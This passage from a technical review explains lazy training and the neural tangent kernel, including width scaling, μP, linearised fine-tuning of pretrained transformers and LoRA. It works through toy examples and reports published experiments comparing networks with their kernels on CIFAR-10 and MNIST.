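If a and b both start at 0.2 instead, the same change takes the output from 0.04 to 0.44. The squared length of the gradient is 0.08, so the ratio of the change to the squared length is 5. Because the output is so insensitive to the weights, the linearised model has to move each weight by 1, to a = b = 1.2. The real function there is 1.44, while the linearised model predicts 0.44.

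| Starting weights | Change in output | Laziness ratio | Target | Real output at the linear solution | Gain recovered by post-hoc linearisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 4.40 | 4.41 | 98% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 8.00 | 9.00 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.44 | 1.44 | 46% |

A small ratio guarantees lazy training, but training can still be lazy when the ratio is large. The formula uses the worst-case curvature over all directions, and the weights may move in directions where the function curves much less.

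Multiplying any model's change in output by a large enough factor α also makes it lazy, without adding weights. The model becomes f(x; w₀) + α·(f(x; w) − f(x; w₀)). The initial error stays the same, while the curvature grows by a factor of α and the squared gradient by α², so the ratio falls by a factor of α. In the toy example with starting weights of 0.2, setting α = 100 lowers the ratio from 5 to 0.05. The linearised model now reaches the target of 0.44 by moving each weight by only 0.01, and the same move gives a real output of 0.45.

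Larger starting weights have a similar effect. Doubling both weights of the toy multiplies its output by 4, and multiplying all the weights of a q-layer network with ReLU activations and no biases by λ multiplies its output by λ^q. Raising the toy's starting weights from 0.2 to 2 is the same as setting α = 100, so both changes reduce the ratio from 5 to 0.05. This works only if the starting output does not grow with the weights, since otherwise the initial error grows too.

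Chizat and colleagues therefore say that laziness is due less to the number of parameters than to an implicit choice of scale. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues, because under the usual random initialisation the units' contributions to the initial output largely cancel, while their gradients add up. Widening the network makes its output more sensitive to the weights without raising the initial error, so the ratio falls. The question is what happens if the output scale shrinks as the network widens.

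### Scaling that keeps the features moving

Mean-field scaling divides the sum over hidden units by n instead of √n. In the copies example, the linear model's error then no longer disappears as the width grows. The output is f = (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ with every weight starting at 1, and the task is to raise it from 1 to 2. Each derivative is 1/n, so the linear model reaches 2 by moving all 2n weights by ½. With those weights, the real output is 1.5² = 2.25 at any width.

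| Number of copies | Laziness ratio, divide by √n | Real rise | Laziness ratio, divide by n | Real rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1.025 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.0025 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Because each gradient is smaller under mean-field scaling, the learning rate has to grow in proportion to the width n for training to take the same time. Individual weights then move by an amount comparable to their own size, which changes the hidden units' activations.

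Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on data generated by a small network with three hidden units and 100 inputs. When they divided by √n, wider networks trained lazily and did worse on test data. When they divided by n, the test error stayed close to zero at large width.

In deeper networks, shrinking every layer would make the signal vanish, so the maximal-update parametrisation, or μP, keeps the hidden layers at their usual scale and shrinks only the output. Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023), in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, write it as the NTK parametrisation with the output divided by a further γ₀√n and the learning rate multiplied by γ₀²n. The factor √n stops the laziness ratio from falling as width grows, and the constant γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. Training is still lazy if γ₀ is very small, so we cannot tell how linear a given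 network is from the name of its parametrisation alone.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, which proposed μP, divides a general class of width scalings into those that allow feature learning in the infinite-width limit and those that lead to the kernel regime. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result for the NTK limit from plain gradient descent to adaptive optimisers such as Adam. It adds that "pretraining is futile in this limit", since fine-tuning would go the same way as training from a random start.

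The difference between the two scalings at finite width is easiest to calculate for a deep linear network, which is a product of weight matrices with no activation functions. It is linear in its input but not in its weights, so it can still learn features. In *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) derive the network's training and test error when the width, the input dimension and the number of training examples are all large and in fixed proportion. Their central quantity is ν, the ratio of width to input dimension.

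At a fixed learning rate, the part of each update that changes the features shrinks with width ν as 1/√ν under NTK scaling, so it is ten times weaker in a network 100 times as wide. Under mean-field scaling it stays the same. In the formula for the test error, the term for randomness from limited width has a prefactor that falls as 1/ν under mean-field scaling. Under NTK scaling the prefactor does not fall, and even infinitely wide networks differ from one random start to the next.

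Under μP, the best learning rate is about the same at every width, so it can be tuned on a small network and reused on a large one. Under NTK scaling, it rises with width. Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute this to feature learning weakening as width grows, which a larger learning rate partly offsets.

Park and colleagues had already measured such a rise in networks without batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling activations). The best ratio of learning rate to batch size grew in proportion to width in the NTK parametrisation and stayed constant in the standard one. They explain this by wider networks needing more noise in stochastic gradient descent to reach their best test accuracy. Whatever the explanation, a learning rate that is stable at every width is not the best one at every width, and a wide network trained at its best rate may be less linear than one trained at a small fixed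 rate.

Deep linear networks can represent only linear functions of the input, and the theory of them assumes random data and random starting weights, so it cannot predict how far a pretrained network's features move in fine-tuning.

### What reparametrising does to a pretrained network

Even after pretraining has set a network's weights, we can rewrite layer l as W_l = c_l·ω_l, with c_l = σ/√n_l for a layer with n_l inputs, and linearise the network in ω instead of W. Any change in W_l corresponds to a change in ω_l that is 1/c_l times as large, so the two linearised models can represent exactly the same functions.

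The kernel does change. If k_l is the part of the standard kernel that comes from layer l, the reparametrised kernel is

k(x, x′) = Σ_l c_l² · k_l(x, x′).

A ridge penalty of strength β on the change in ω is, in terms of W,

β · Σ_l ‖ΔW_l‖² / c_l².

A layer with a small c_l therefore contributes less to the kernel, and the penalty on moving its weights is larger. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that, for gradient descent, this is equivalent to keeping the standard parametrisation and multiplying each layer's learning rate by c_l². They also prove that a wide network stays close to its linearisation when training includes a penalty on distance from the starting weights, a case that the earlier proof did not cover.

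Reweighting the layers' kernels can change predictions a great deal without changing the fit to the training data. Suppose a network has two layers, A and B, and its output on a single training example needs to rise by 1. Each layer's kernel gives the training example a similarity of 1 to itself, but its similarity to a test input is 1 according to layer A and 0 according to layer B. With c² = 1 for both layers, kernel regression without a penalty raises the test output by 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If c² for layer B is 0.01 instead, the test output rises by 1/1.01 = 0.99. Both models fit the training example exactly.

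With a penalty of strength 1, reducing layer B also changes the fit. The training output rises by 0.67 with equal weights and by 0.50 with layer B reduced, because using layer B now incurs a larger penalty.

The NTK parametrisation can weight parameters' contributions to the kernel very unequally in practice. In RoBERTa-base, most weight matrices take 768 inputs, but one matrix in each feed-forward block takes 3,072. With σ = 1, that matrix would count a quarter as much as the others. Biases keep a factor of 1, so relative to most weight matrices they would count 768 times as much as in the standard kernel.

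Giving every parameter the same factor c does not change how linear training is. The curvature and the squared length of the gradient both scale by c², so the laziness ratio stays the same. Writing a pretrained network's weights in different units therefore does not make it more linear. Factors or learning rates that differ between layers can change the ratio, because they change how much each layer moves. Preconditioning, which LQF uses, also rescales directions within a layer.

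Fine-tuning studies probably rarely use the NTK parametrisation. Lee and colleagues describe it as "not commonly used for training neural networks", and Bordelon and colleagues list the standard parametrisation as PyTorch's default. Anyone who loads a pretrained model and differentiates its output with respect to the stored weights gets the standard kernel, in which every parameter counts equally. A study that converted the weights to the NTK parametrisation would compare fine-tuning with a different kernel, so its scores would not be directly comparable with those of other studies.

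## What theory says when training starts from pretrained weights

The infinite-width theorem seems to rule out transfer, the benefit that a network brings from one task to the next. A network pretrained in the kernel regime would still have its random kernel, and could carry only its starting output, f(x; w₀), into the new task. When the new task has different labels, people usually replace the last layer with a randomly initialised one, called a head, which discards the old output too. Malladi and colleagues cite *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* for a proof that fine-tuning a network pretrained in the kernel regime is the same as training from scratch if the network is given a new head.

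Real networks probably do not pretrain in the kernel regime, and the gradient features at their pretrained weights depend on everything they have learned, however non-linear that learning was.

A network with four weights shows the difference:

f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, with kernel k(x, x′) = (a₁² + b₁²)x₁x₁′ + (a₂² + b₂²)x₂x₂′

All the weights start at 1, so both inputs have a coefficient of 2 in the kernel. Pretraining fits the network to the function 9x₁ + x₂, which moves a₁ and b₁ from 1 to 3. This is far from linear, because the model linearised at the starting weights would have moved them to 5, where the real network's coefficient on x₁ is 25 instead of 9. After pretraining, the kernel's coefficients are 18 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

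The new task is 10x₁ + x₂, with one training example, x = (1, 1), whose target is 11. Linearised fine-tuning has to raise the output from 10 to 11, and it divides the increase between the inputs in proportion to the kernel's coefficients. The errors below are for uncorrelated test inputs with mean 0 and variance 1.

| What carries over from pretraining | Function after training | Mean squared test error |
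|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5x₁ + 5.5x₂ | 40.5 |
| Starting output only | 9.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 0.5 |
| Starting output and kernel | 9.9x₁ + 1.1x₂ | 0.02 |

Pretraining in the kernel regime would give the error of 0.5. Real pretraining gives 0.02, because it also makes the kernel more sensitive to x₁. The fine-tuning is nearly linear even though the pretraining was not. At the weights found by training the linearised model, the real network's output on the training example is 11.025.

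### What a linear model keeps from its starting weights

The middle row of the table is a case of a general result about linear regression from pretrained weights. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, start from the weights θ_S that solve a source task and train on a target task with true weights θ_T, using fewer examples than there are weights. Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, so

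final weights = (θ_T in the directions the data span) + (θ_S in all other directions).

The test error depends only on the difference θ_T − θ_S in the directions that the training data do not span. This is one explanation for why a model with millions of weights does not overfit a few dozen examples, since fine-tuning leaves the weights at their pretrained values in most directions.

The result also holds for the linearised model if gradient features replace the inputs. The difference θ_T − θ_S is then the weight change that would solve the new task.

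The error depends on the spread of the target data as well as the distance between the two tasks. In the error bound that Shachaf and colleagues prove, the contribution from task differences along the data's high-variance directions shrinks as n^(−1.5) with the number of examples n, but only as n^(−0.5) along the low-variance directions. They tested the bound on pairs of digit-recognition tasks. With 15 target examples, its correlation with accuracy had an R² of 0.89, compared with 0.68 for the plain squared distance.

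The theory assumes that the targets are noiseless, that the linear model can fit them exactly, and that the source task was learned perfectly. Real fine-tuning data are noisy, and the pretrained gradient features may not be able to express the new task. The theory also assumes linearity, so it cannot show whether full fine-tuning is linear.

### When the pretrained network has almost solved the task

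Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning becomes linear for certain tasks as the network's width n grows. Their argument uses the output derivative χ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. With squared loss, χ is proportional to the error, and with cross-entropy, its size is one minus the probability the network gives to the correct label.

Their formal definition of kernel behaviour has two conditions, which must hold at every step t of fine-tuning as n goes to infinity:

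- Linearisation: (f_t − f_{t−1})/χ_max has the same limit as ∇f_{t−1} · (w_t − w_{t−1})/χ_max.
- Fixed features: ‖∇f_t − ∇f₀‖² divided by the largest value of ‖∇f₀‖² on any input goes to zero, for each weight matrix.

Here χ_max is the largest output derivative on the new task before fine-tuning. The linearisation condition divides by χ_max because the changes in output may shrink to zero, and the condition would then hold trivially without the division.

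The theorem covers prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns a task into filling in a blank and so requires no new weights. To classify a film review, for example, one adds "It was ___" and compares the probabilities that the pretrained model gives to "great" and "terrible". Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if χ goes to zero on every example as the pretrained network gets wider, which means that a wide enough network solves the task before any fine-tuning.

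"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" proves that fine-tuning on a natural task shows kernel behaviour if the network's output does not blow up with width, training can still change that output, and the network can be written as a "Tensor Program", a sequence of matrix multiplications, coordinate-wise functions and averages. Transformers can be written this way.

The proof uses the fact that every gradient descent update has χ as a factor. If χ shrinks as n^(−d), fine-tuning at the pretraining learning rate is equivalent to training with errors of ordinary size and a learning rate n^d times smaller. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* assigns each width scaling a number r, which is zero if features keep changing in the limit and positive in the kernel regime. Reducing the learning rate by a factor of n^d adds d to r. A network that learned features during pretraining,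 at r = 0, therefore fine-tunes in the kernel regime, at r = d. The errors also stay small during fine-tuning, because each step changes the output by an amount of order χ.

Malladi and colleagues illustrate this with a three-layer linear network, f(x) = VᵀWUx, in which V is frozen. One gradient step on a training example x₁ changes the output on x by

−χ · k(x, x₁) + η_U η_W χ² ‖V‖² (x₁ · x) f₀(x₁),

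where η_U and η_W are the two matrices' learning rates, which the kernel k also includes. The linearised model gives the part proportional to χ and misses the part proportional to χ². Under μP, the scaling that keeps features changing at any width, the coefficients of χ and χ² stay about the same size as the network widens. In pretraining χ is of order 1, so the missing part matters. On a natural task it becomes negligible.

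If U and W are single numbers and V = 1, this is the toy function a·b·x. At a = b = 2, x = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 4 gives a linear part of 3.2 and a missing part of 0.64, which is 20% as large. With an error of 0.04, the missing part is 0.2% of the linear part. A natural task is one for which the initial error in the numerator of the laziness ratio vanishes.

This is a demanding assumption. In the limit, the pretrained model needs no fine-tuning, and the theorem describes the direction of changes that shrink to zero. Malladi and colleagues compared the average output derivative of RoBERTa-base (width 768) with that of RoBERTa-large (width 1,024). From the smaller model to the larger, it fell on four of nine tasks, stayed the same on two and rose on three. The values ranged from 0.25 to 0.56, and a model that gives two labels equal probability has a value of 0.5. RoBERTa-large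 also has twice as many layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width, but it offers little evidence that these tasks are natural.

Adam needs a further assumption. Early in training, with a small learning rate, it behaves roughly like SignGD, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. The matching kernel is

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)).

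In the four-weight example, the gradient features at x = (1, 1) are (3, 3, 1, 1). Their signs are all 1, so SignGD would divide an increase of 1 into 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, where gradient descent divides it into 0.9 and 0.1. With SignGD, a small error no longer makes the steps small, so Malladi and colleagues assume that the fine-tuning learning rate shrinks in proportion to χ_max. They note that the best learning rates for fine-tuning are smaller than those for pretraining. They also cite concurrent work that found that no kernel describes the later stages of training with Adam and large batches.

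### Why a new head breaks the condition

A randomly initialised head combines the pretrained activations in a way unrelated to the new labels. On a two-way task, it gives the correct label a probability of about one half on average, however wide the network is and however good its activations are. The output derivative therefore stays near 0.5, and the task cannot be natural.

Malladi and colleagues add that without the naturalness condition, fine-tuning will not show kernel behaviour if the network learned features in pretraining. They assume that the learning rate keeps its pretraining scale, so a much smaller rate could still keep training linear.

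Another remedy is to train the head as a linear probe before training the other weights, as in the paper's experiments with new heads. This reduces the initial error, but the condition would hold only if the probe's error went to zero as width grew. Moreover, the theorem covers only networks with no added parameters.

### LoRA as a random projection of the gradients

LoRA replaces a layer's output Wx with Wx + BAx, where W is frozen, A has k rows and B has k columns. The rank k is much smaller than the layer's width. B starts at zero and A starts with random values.

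Write g for the derivative of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. In full fine-tuning, the gradient for W is the outer product of g and x, so the layer's kernel is

(g · g′)(x · x′).

In LoRA, the gradient for A is zero at the start because B is zero, and the gradient for B is the outer product of g and Ax. The kernel is

(g · g′)(Ax · Ax′).

The kernels for LoRA and full fine-tuning differ only because LoRA uses a random matrix to project the inputs down to k dimensions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such projections approximately preserve inner products if k is large enough. Malladi and colleagues conclude that if full fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, LoRA does too, with nearly the same kernel.

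Their bound is informative only when the rank k is large. For N training examples, the probability that any kernel entry is off by more than a set tolerance is at most 4N² · exp(−(ε² − ε³)k/4), where ε is the relative size of the tolerance. With 32 examples, the bound guarantees a 95% chance that all entries are within tolerance only if k is above about 300, even at the most favourable ε. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used LoRA with rank 8, for which the bound is far above 1 and so gives no information. At that rank, the squared length of a projected unit vector has a standard deviation of √(2/8) = 0.5.

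These errors partly cancel when the kernel sums over many layers, and Malladi and colleagues found similar accuracy with the two kernels. Even so, the theorem explains LoRA only where full fine-tuning is already linear. As B moves away from zero, A also starts to train, and the projection changes.

### What a penalty on distance guarantees

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues do not assume that the initial error is small. Their penalty on distance from the pretrained weights adds (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the squared loss. Let E be the length of the vector of initial errors on the training set. Within a distance r of w₀, let G bound how fast the training outputs change with the weights, and let C bound how fast their gradients change. Under gradient flow, they prove that

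‖w_t − w₀‖ ≤ 2GE · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

The loss pushes the weights away from w₀ at a speed of at most 2GE, and the penalty pulls them back at a speed of λ times their distance from it, so they never get further than 2GE/λ away. If λ is at least λ₀ = 2GE/r, the weights stay within distance r of w₀, and the constants G and C remain valid.

The next bound limits the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of the linearised model on the training set:

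gap ≤ 2G²E · (4CE/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

When λ is below λ₀, it holds only until the weights could have moved a distance r. The linearised model in this comparison trains without the penalty.

The bound becomes 4G²CE²t² as λ goes to zero and 2G²Et as λ goes to infinity. The table gives both limits and some values between them at t = 1, with G = E = 1 and the constants assumed to hold everywhere.

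| Penalty λ | Largest possible weight movement | Bound on gap, nearly linear network (C = 0.01) | Bound on gap, strongly curved network (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 0.14 | 3.97 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.77 | 3.68 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.81 | 2.52 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Neither model's training error ever exceeds its starting value E, so the gap is at most 2E, which is 2 here. Values of 2 or more in the table are therefore uninformative, and this includes every value for the strongly curved network. For the nearly linear network, the bound is informative, but the penalty makes it worse. An infinite penalty keeps the real network at its pretrained weights while the unpenalised linear model fits the data, so the true gap grows towards E if the kernel matrix is invertible.

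The bound also grows with time at any λ. At t = 10, it ranges from 4 to 20 for the nearly linear network. The theorem therefore limits how fast the two models can diverge, but it does not prove that they are close when training ends.

The bound on weight movement also limits the gap between the fine-tuned network and the linearised model *at the same weights*, which is the comparison made in post-hoc linearisation. The error of a first-order expansion grows at most with the square of the movement, so if λ is at least λ₀, the gap stays within 2CG²E²/λ² throughout training. With λ = 10 and C = 1, this limit is 0.02. But by the same reasoning, the output can move by at most 2G²E/λ = 0.2 when the initial error is 1, so a penalty this strong keeps the network close to linear by preventing most of the training.

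Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so λ = 0 and the theorem applies only up to time r/(2GE). The theorem also assumes squared loss and gradient flow, whereas Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used cross-entropy and AdamW in their experiments and switched the penalty on and off during training.

### Kernel stability for pretrained transformers

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove kernel stability for a pretrained transformer without assuming that χ vanishes. Their network is a GPT-style transformer decoder without positional encoding. They show that fine-tuning changes the kernel matrix by at most a constant times 1/√d, where d is the embedding dimension. The error of the linearised model is of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. If training stops at the best moment, the test error falls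 at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of target examples. They prove the same rate for a network with a new random head.

Sun and Raskutti first prove that pretraining moves the weights no further than a constant times 1/√d from their random start. A small region around the pretrained weights therefore lies inside a slightly larger region around the random ones, where the gradient features are known to change slowly. This avoids Malladi and colleagues' assumption, but only by putting pretraining itself in the kernel regime. The kernel after pretraining is then nearly the random one, so the "no transfer" objection applies in full, most clearly when the network gets a new head.

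The other assumptions also differ from practice. The theory covers regression with gradient descent, a learning rate proportional to 1/d, and attention scores divided by d instead of the usual √d. Sun and Raskutti also assume that the kernel can represent the difference between the pretrained function and the target.

Their theory predicts that a task needs less data if the kernel's eigenvalues fall faster. If the k-th eigenvalue falls as k^(−2β), the test error should fall as N^(−2β/(2β+1)), where N is the number of training examples. On GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, they estimated β as 0.62 for classifying Amazon reviews, 0.55 for detecting paraphrases and 0.51 for RTE, a test of whether one text implies another. Accuracy followed the same order. But with ten times as much data, the predicted error falls by a factor of 3.6 at β = 0.62 and 3.2 at β = 0.51, so the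 exponents alone predict only a small difference between the tasks.

### When features change in both tasks

*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) uses the mean-field scaling to analyse an infinitely wide network trained on one task and then another. The parameter γ₁ sets the strength of feature learning in pretraining, and γ₂ sets it on the new task. Training on either task is lazy when its γ is near zero.

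They calculate what pretraining does to the kernel in a simple case, a linear network with one hidden layer and unlimited source data. If the source task depends on the input only through the direction β, the kernel of the hidden activations changes from x · x′ to

x · x′ + (s/D)(β · x)(β · x′), with s = √(1 + γ₁²) − 1,

where D is the input dimension. Lazy pretraining gives s = 0 and leaves the kernel as it was, which is the "no transfer" objection again. Otherwise the kernel becomes more sensitive to the direction that mattered in pretraining.

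Lauditi and colleagues then freeze the hidden layer and train only the output weights. They call this fine-tuning, but it is a linear probe. With half as many target examples as input dimensions, the test error without pretraining is 0.5, where predicting zero would score 1. With s = 4, the error falls to 0.06 if the two tasks depend on the same direction and to 0.39 if their directions have a similarity of 0.5.

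More feature learning is not always better. With limited source data, the kernel also becomes sensitive to directions that reflect sampling noise, and pretraining can then make the error worse. As γ₁ goes to infinity, the kernel responds to a single direction. In this limit, with enough source data and a similarity of 0.5, the error is 0.75 for any number of target examples, which is worse than no pretraining in the case above.

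If γ₂ is above zero, the hidden units continue to change during the new task, starting from where pretraining left them. The theory gives equations for this case, which Lauditi and colleagues compared with two-layer ReLU networks of width 20,000. They pretrained the networks to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes using 10,000 images, then trained them to distinguish two other classes using 200. The equations predicted the test losses well. Pretraining reduced the loss at every γ₂ they tried, and larger values of γ₂ visibly changed the distribution of hidden activations. A very wide pretrained network can therefore behave non-linearly during fine-tuning. This does not contradict Malladi and colleagues' theorem, which applies when the initial error on the new task goes to zero as width grows.

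The formulas for average test error assume linear tasks and random inputs with no preferred direction, and the general equations describe fully connected networks under gradient flow. The researchers choose γ₂ in these experiments, but a pretrained language model has no such setting. The theory does not give a value of γ₂ for the model, so one has to measure how far the model's kernel moves during fine-tuning.

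## Experiments on networks trained from a random start

The wide-network theorem holds for random starting weights in the limit of infinite width. Experiments on finite networks trained from a random start can show how wide a network must be in practice for the linear model to be a good approximation, and how much accuracy the linear model loses.

### How closely wide networks follow their linearisations

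Lee and colleagues trained networks and their linearised models side by side, at learning rates small enough to approximate gradient flow. Their four main comparisons covered different architectures and optimisers.

| Network | Width | Training data | Loss and optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | 2,048 | 256 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | squared loss, gradient descent on all data at once |
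| Convolutional, 3 hidden layers | 512 | 128 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | squared loss, gradient descent with momentum |
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | 2,048 | 50,000 MNIST digits | cross-entropy, momentum, batches of 64 |
| Wide residual network | 1,024 | all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images | squared loss, momentum, batches of 8 |

The width of a convolutional network is its number of channels, which correspond to hidden units. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. In all four cases, the real network's outputs and losses nearly matched those of the linearised model. Lee and colleagues show this in plots but do not tabulate the differences.

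The gap between the two models shrank as the networks widened and grew as the training set increased from 32 to 4,096 examples. With cross-entropy loss, the gap could also become large late in training in narrower networks, where the two models had already diverged before the outputs began to grow steadily.

To measure how far the weights move, Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST digits for 131,072 steps. Relative to their starting size, the input and output weight matrices changed by about 1/√n at width n, and the matrices between hidden layers by only about 1/n. Each matrix moves about the same distance as the network widens, but a matrix between two hidden layers has n² entries, so that distance is a smaller fraction of its starting size.

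Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, measured the growth of the kernel's trace, the sum of the squared lengths of the gradient features. They trained fully connected networks of three and four layers on 100 images, using Adam and cross-entropy, up to the lowest test loss. For a given fall in the logarithm of the training loss, the trace rose by about the same amount at every width. Wider networks start with a larger trace, so their relative growth was smaller. In wide networks, the relative growth fell with width n as n^(−0.8) for three layers and n^(−0.7) for four, so a tenfold increase in width cuts it to between 16% and 20% of its previous value. This decline is faster than the 1/√n that the theorem guarantees, but slower than the 1/n that Lee and colleagues saw.

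Nikolaou and colleagues report that kernel behaviour starts at a width of about 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing images) and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They point out that the feed-forward layers of large language models are more than ten times as wide. For example, those in Mistral-7B have 14,336 units.

These thresholds come from training on 100 images, but the kernel changes more with more data. When Nikolaou and colleagues trained very small networks on larger and larger datasets, the kernel's trace started at the same value but grew more during training. The thresholds for language models, which train on vastly more data, are probably much higher.

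### What a fixed kernel costs on CIFAR-10

The cost of linearity only shows up in a comparison with networks that train freely.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, made this comparison for convolutional networks. They gave the first efficient algorithm for computing the infinite-width kernel of such a network exactly, and used that kernel for kernel regression on the full CIFAR-10 training set. They trained finite networks with 1,024 channels, using squared loss and the best of three learning rates. To keep the comparison fair, they used no batch normalisation or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Half of the architectures used global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the output layer.

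| Layers | Network | Kernel | Network with pooling | Kernel with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

These accuracies are out of date. In 2019, 77.4% was a record for a kernel fixed without using the training data, ten points above the previous best, and the networks were deliberately plain. The differences between the columns are still informative. The best network beat the best kernel by 6.3 points, but the shallowest networks did worse than their kernels. Without pooling, the networks improved with every increase in depth while the kernel stayed at about 65%, so the kernel was 11.5 points behind at 21 layers.

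Pooling raised the best kernel accuracy by 11.4 points, which is more than the gap between the best kernel and the best network. Much of what makes a convolutional network good at images therefore comes from its architecture, and the kernel shares it without learning any features.

Arora and colleagues conclude that finite width has benefits. But their comparison changes more than width, because the finite networks also trained at ordinary learning rates. A later paper by the same group says that the optimisation procedure may account for part of the gap. *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) gives a more specific explanation for a related class of models, infinitely wide Bayesian networks. Their kernel depends only on the network's settings and not on the data, so they cannot learn representations.

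Linearising a finite network at its random start can be even worse. Arora and colleagues found that on a two-class task, aeroplanes against cars, the empirical NTK of a network with 128 channels could be 5 percentage points less accurate than the exact infinite-width kernel. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that the empirical kernel predicts a finite network's training better than the infinite-width formula does. The empirical kernel includes the random irregularities of one particular network, which help to predict how that network will train but are noise for the task.

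### Small training sets

With little data, the fixed kernel does better than the trained network. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) compared the infinite-width kernel of a 14-layer convolutional network with ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network, on random subsets of CIFAR-10.

| Training images | ResNet-34 | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
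| 10 | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| 80 | 23.3% | 25.5% |
| 320 | 33.2% | 36.6% |
| 640 | 41.7% | 42.6% |
| 1,280 | 49.1% | 48.9% |

The kernel's lead was largest at 320 images and had disappeared by 1,280. At 10 images, its lead of 0.7 points was smaller than the variation between random subsets, about 2 points. ResNet-34 also has a different architecture from the network that defines the kernel, so the results reflect differences in architecture as well as training method.

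A test on 90 small classification datasets from the UCI repository avoids this problem, because both the kernel and the finite networks were fully connected. The kernel, used in a support vector machine instead of kernel regression, had an average accuracy of 81.95%. Finite networks averaged 81.02% with the NTK parametrisation's initialisation and 80.88% with a standard one. Random forests, the strongest method in an earlier comparison on these datasets, averaged 81.56%. The kernel and the networks were within 5 points of each other on every dataset, whereas other methods sometimes differed from them by as much as 20.

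Arora and colleagues suggest that the kernel does better because its predictions do not depend on a random start. This matters most when there are few training examples to correct a bad start.

Another reason is that the weights don't need to move as far to fit a small training set. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained networks to tell the groups apart, using training sets of different sizes. The real networks had a clear advantage over their linearised models mostly on the larger sets. On the smaller sets, the weights ended up closer to where they started, so the linear approximation had less error.

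### Which tasks suit the starting kernel

The same study asked what the kernel at the random start can predict about a task. It measures alignment as

α(f) = average of f(x) · k(x, x′) · f(x′) over pairs of inputs = Σⱼ λⱼcⱼ²,

where f(x) is the label of x (+1 or −1), λⱼ is the kernel's j-th largest eigenvalue and cⱼ is the component of the labels along the matching eigenfunction, the extension of an eigenvector to all inputs.

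Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a series of tasks of known difficulty by labelling each CIFAR-10 image with the sign of the kernel's j-th eigenfunction. They trained a small fully connected network, the small convolutional network LeNet, and the 18-layer ResNet18, along with the linearised model of each. As j increased, accuracy fell for both the real and the linearised networks. ResNet18 also took longer to fit the tasks with small eigenvalues, and its weights moved further. The kernel's eigenvalues therefore gave the correct order of difficulty even for networks that did not train linearly.

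Alignment with the starting kernel did not predict which model would be more accurate. On these tasks the linearised models were more accurate than the real networks, often by a wide margin. On another set, where the label depended only on which side of a plane the input lay, the kernel again ranked the tasks correctly, but the real networks were far more accurate. With MNIST digits in place of CIFAR-10 images, the more accurate model switched between LeNet and its linearised version at around the 500th eigenfunction. Alignment is useful for comparing the difficulty of tasks, but it does not predict how much accuracy a linear model will lose on any one of them.

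### How the kernel changes, and how soon

On the two-group CIFAR-10 task, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the fraction of the label vector's length that lay along the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors. Training raised this fraction from 26% to 64% in the fully connected network, from 26% to 83% in LeNet and from 23% to 97% in ResNet18. Test accuracies followed the same order, at 67.6%, 75.0% and 81.4%. For random labels on the 12,000 images they used, the fraction would be about 6%.

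The kernel changes mostly in the direction of the target function. When a network trained on one eigenfunction, its kernel's alignment with that eigenfunction grew much more than its alignment with any other of the first 1,000. This explains why real networks fit their training data much sooner than linearised ones.

Changes in the kernel during training can also harm generalisation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained ResNet18 on the 400th eigenfunction, then trained a linear model on the same task using the gradient features from the end of that run. The linear model fitted the training labels much faster than the one linearised at the random start, but its test accuracy was much lower, about the same as ResNet18's. The kernel had adapted to the training labels in a way that did not generalise.

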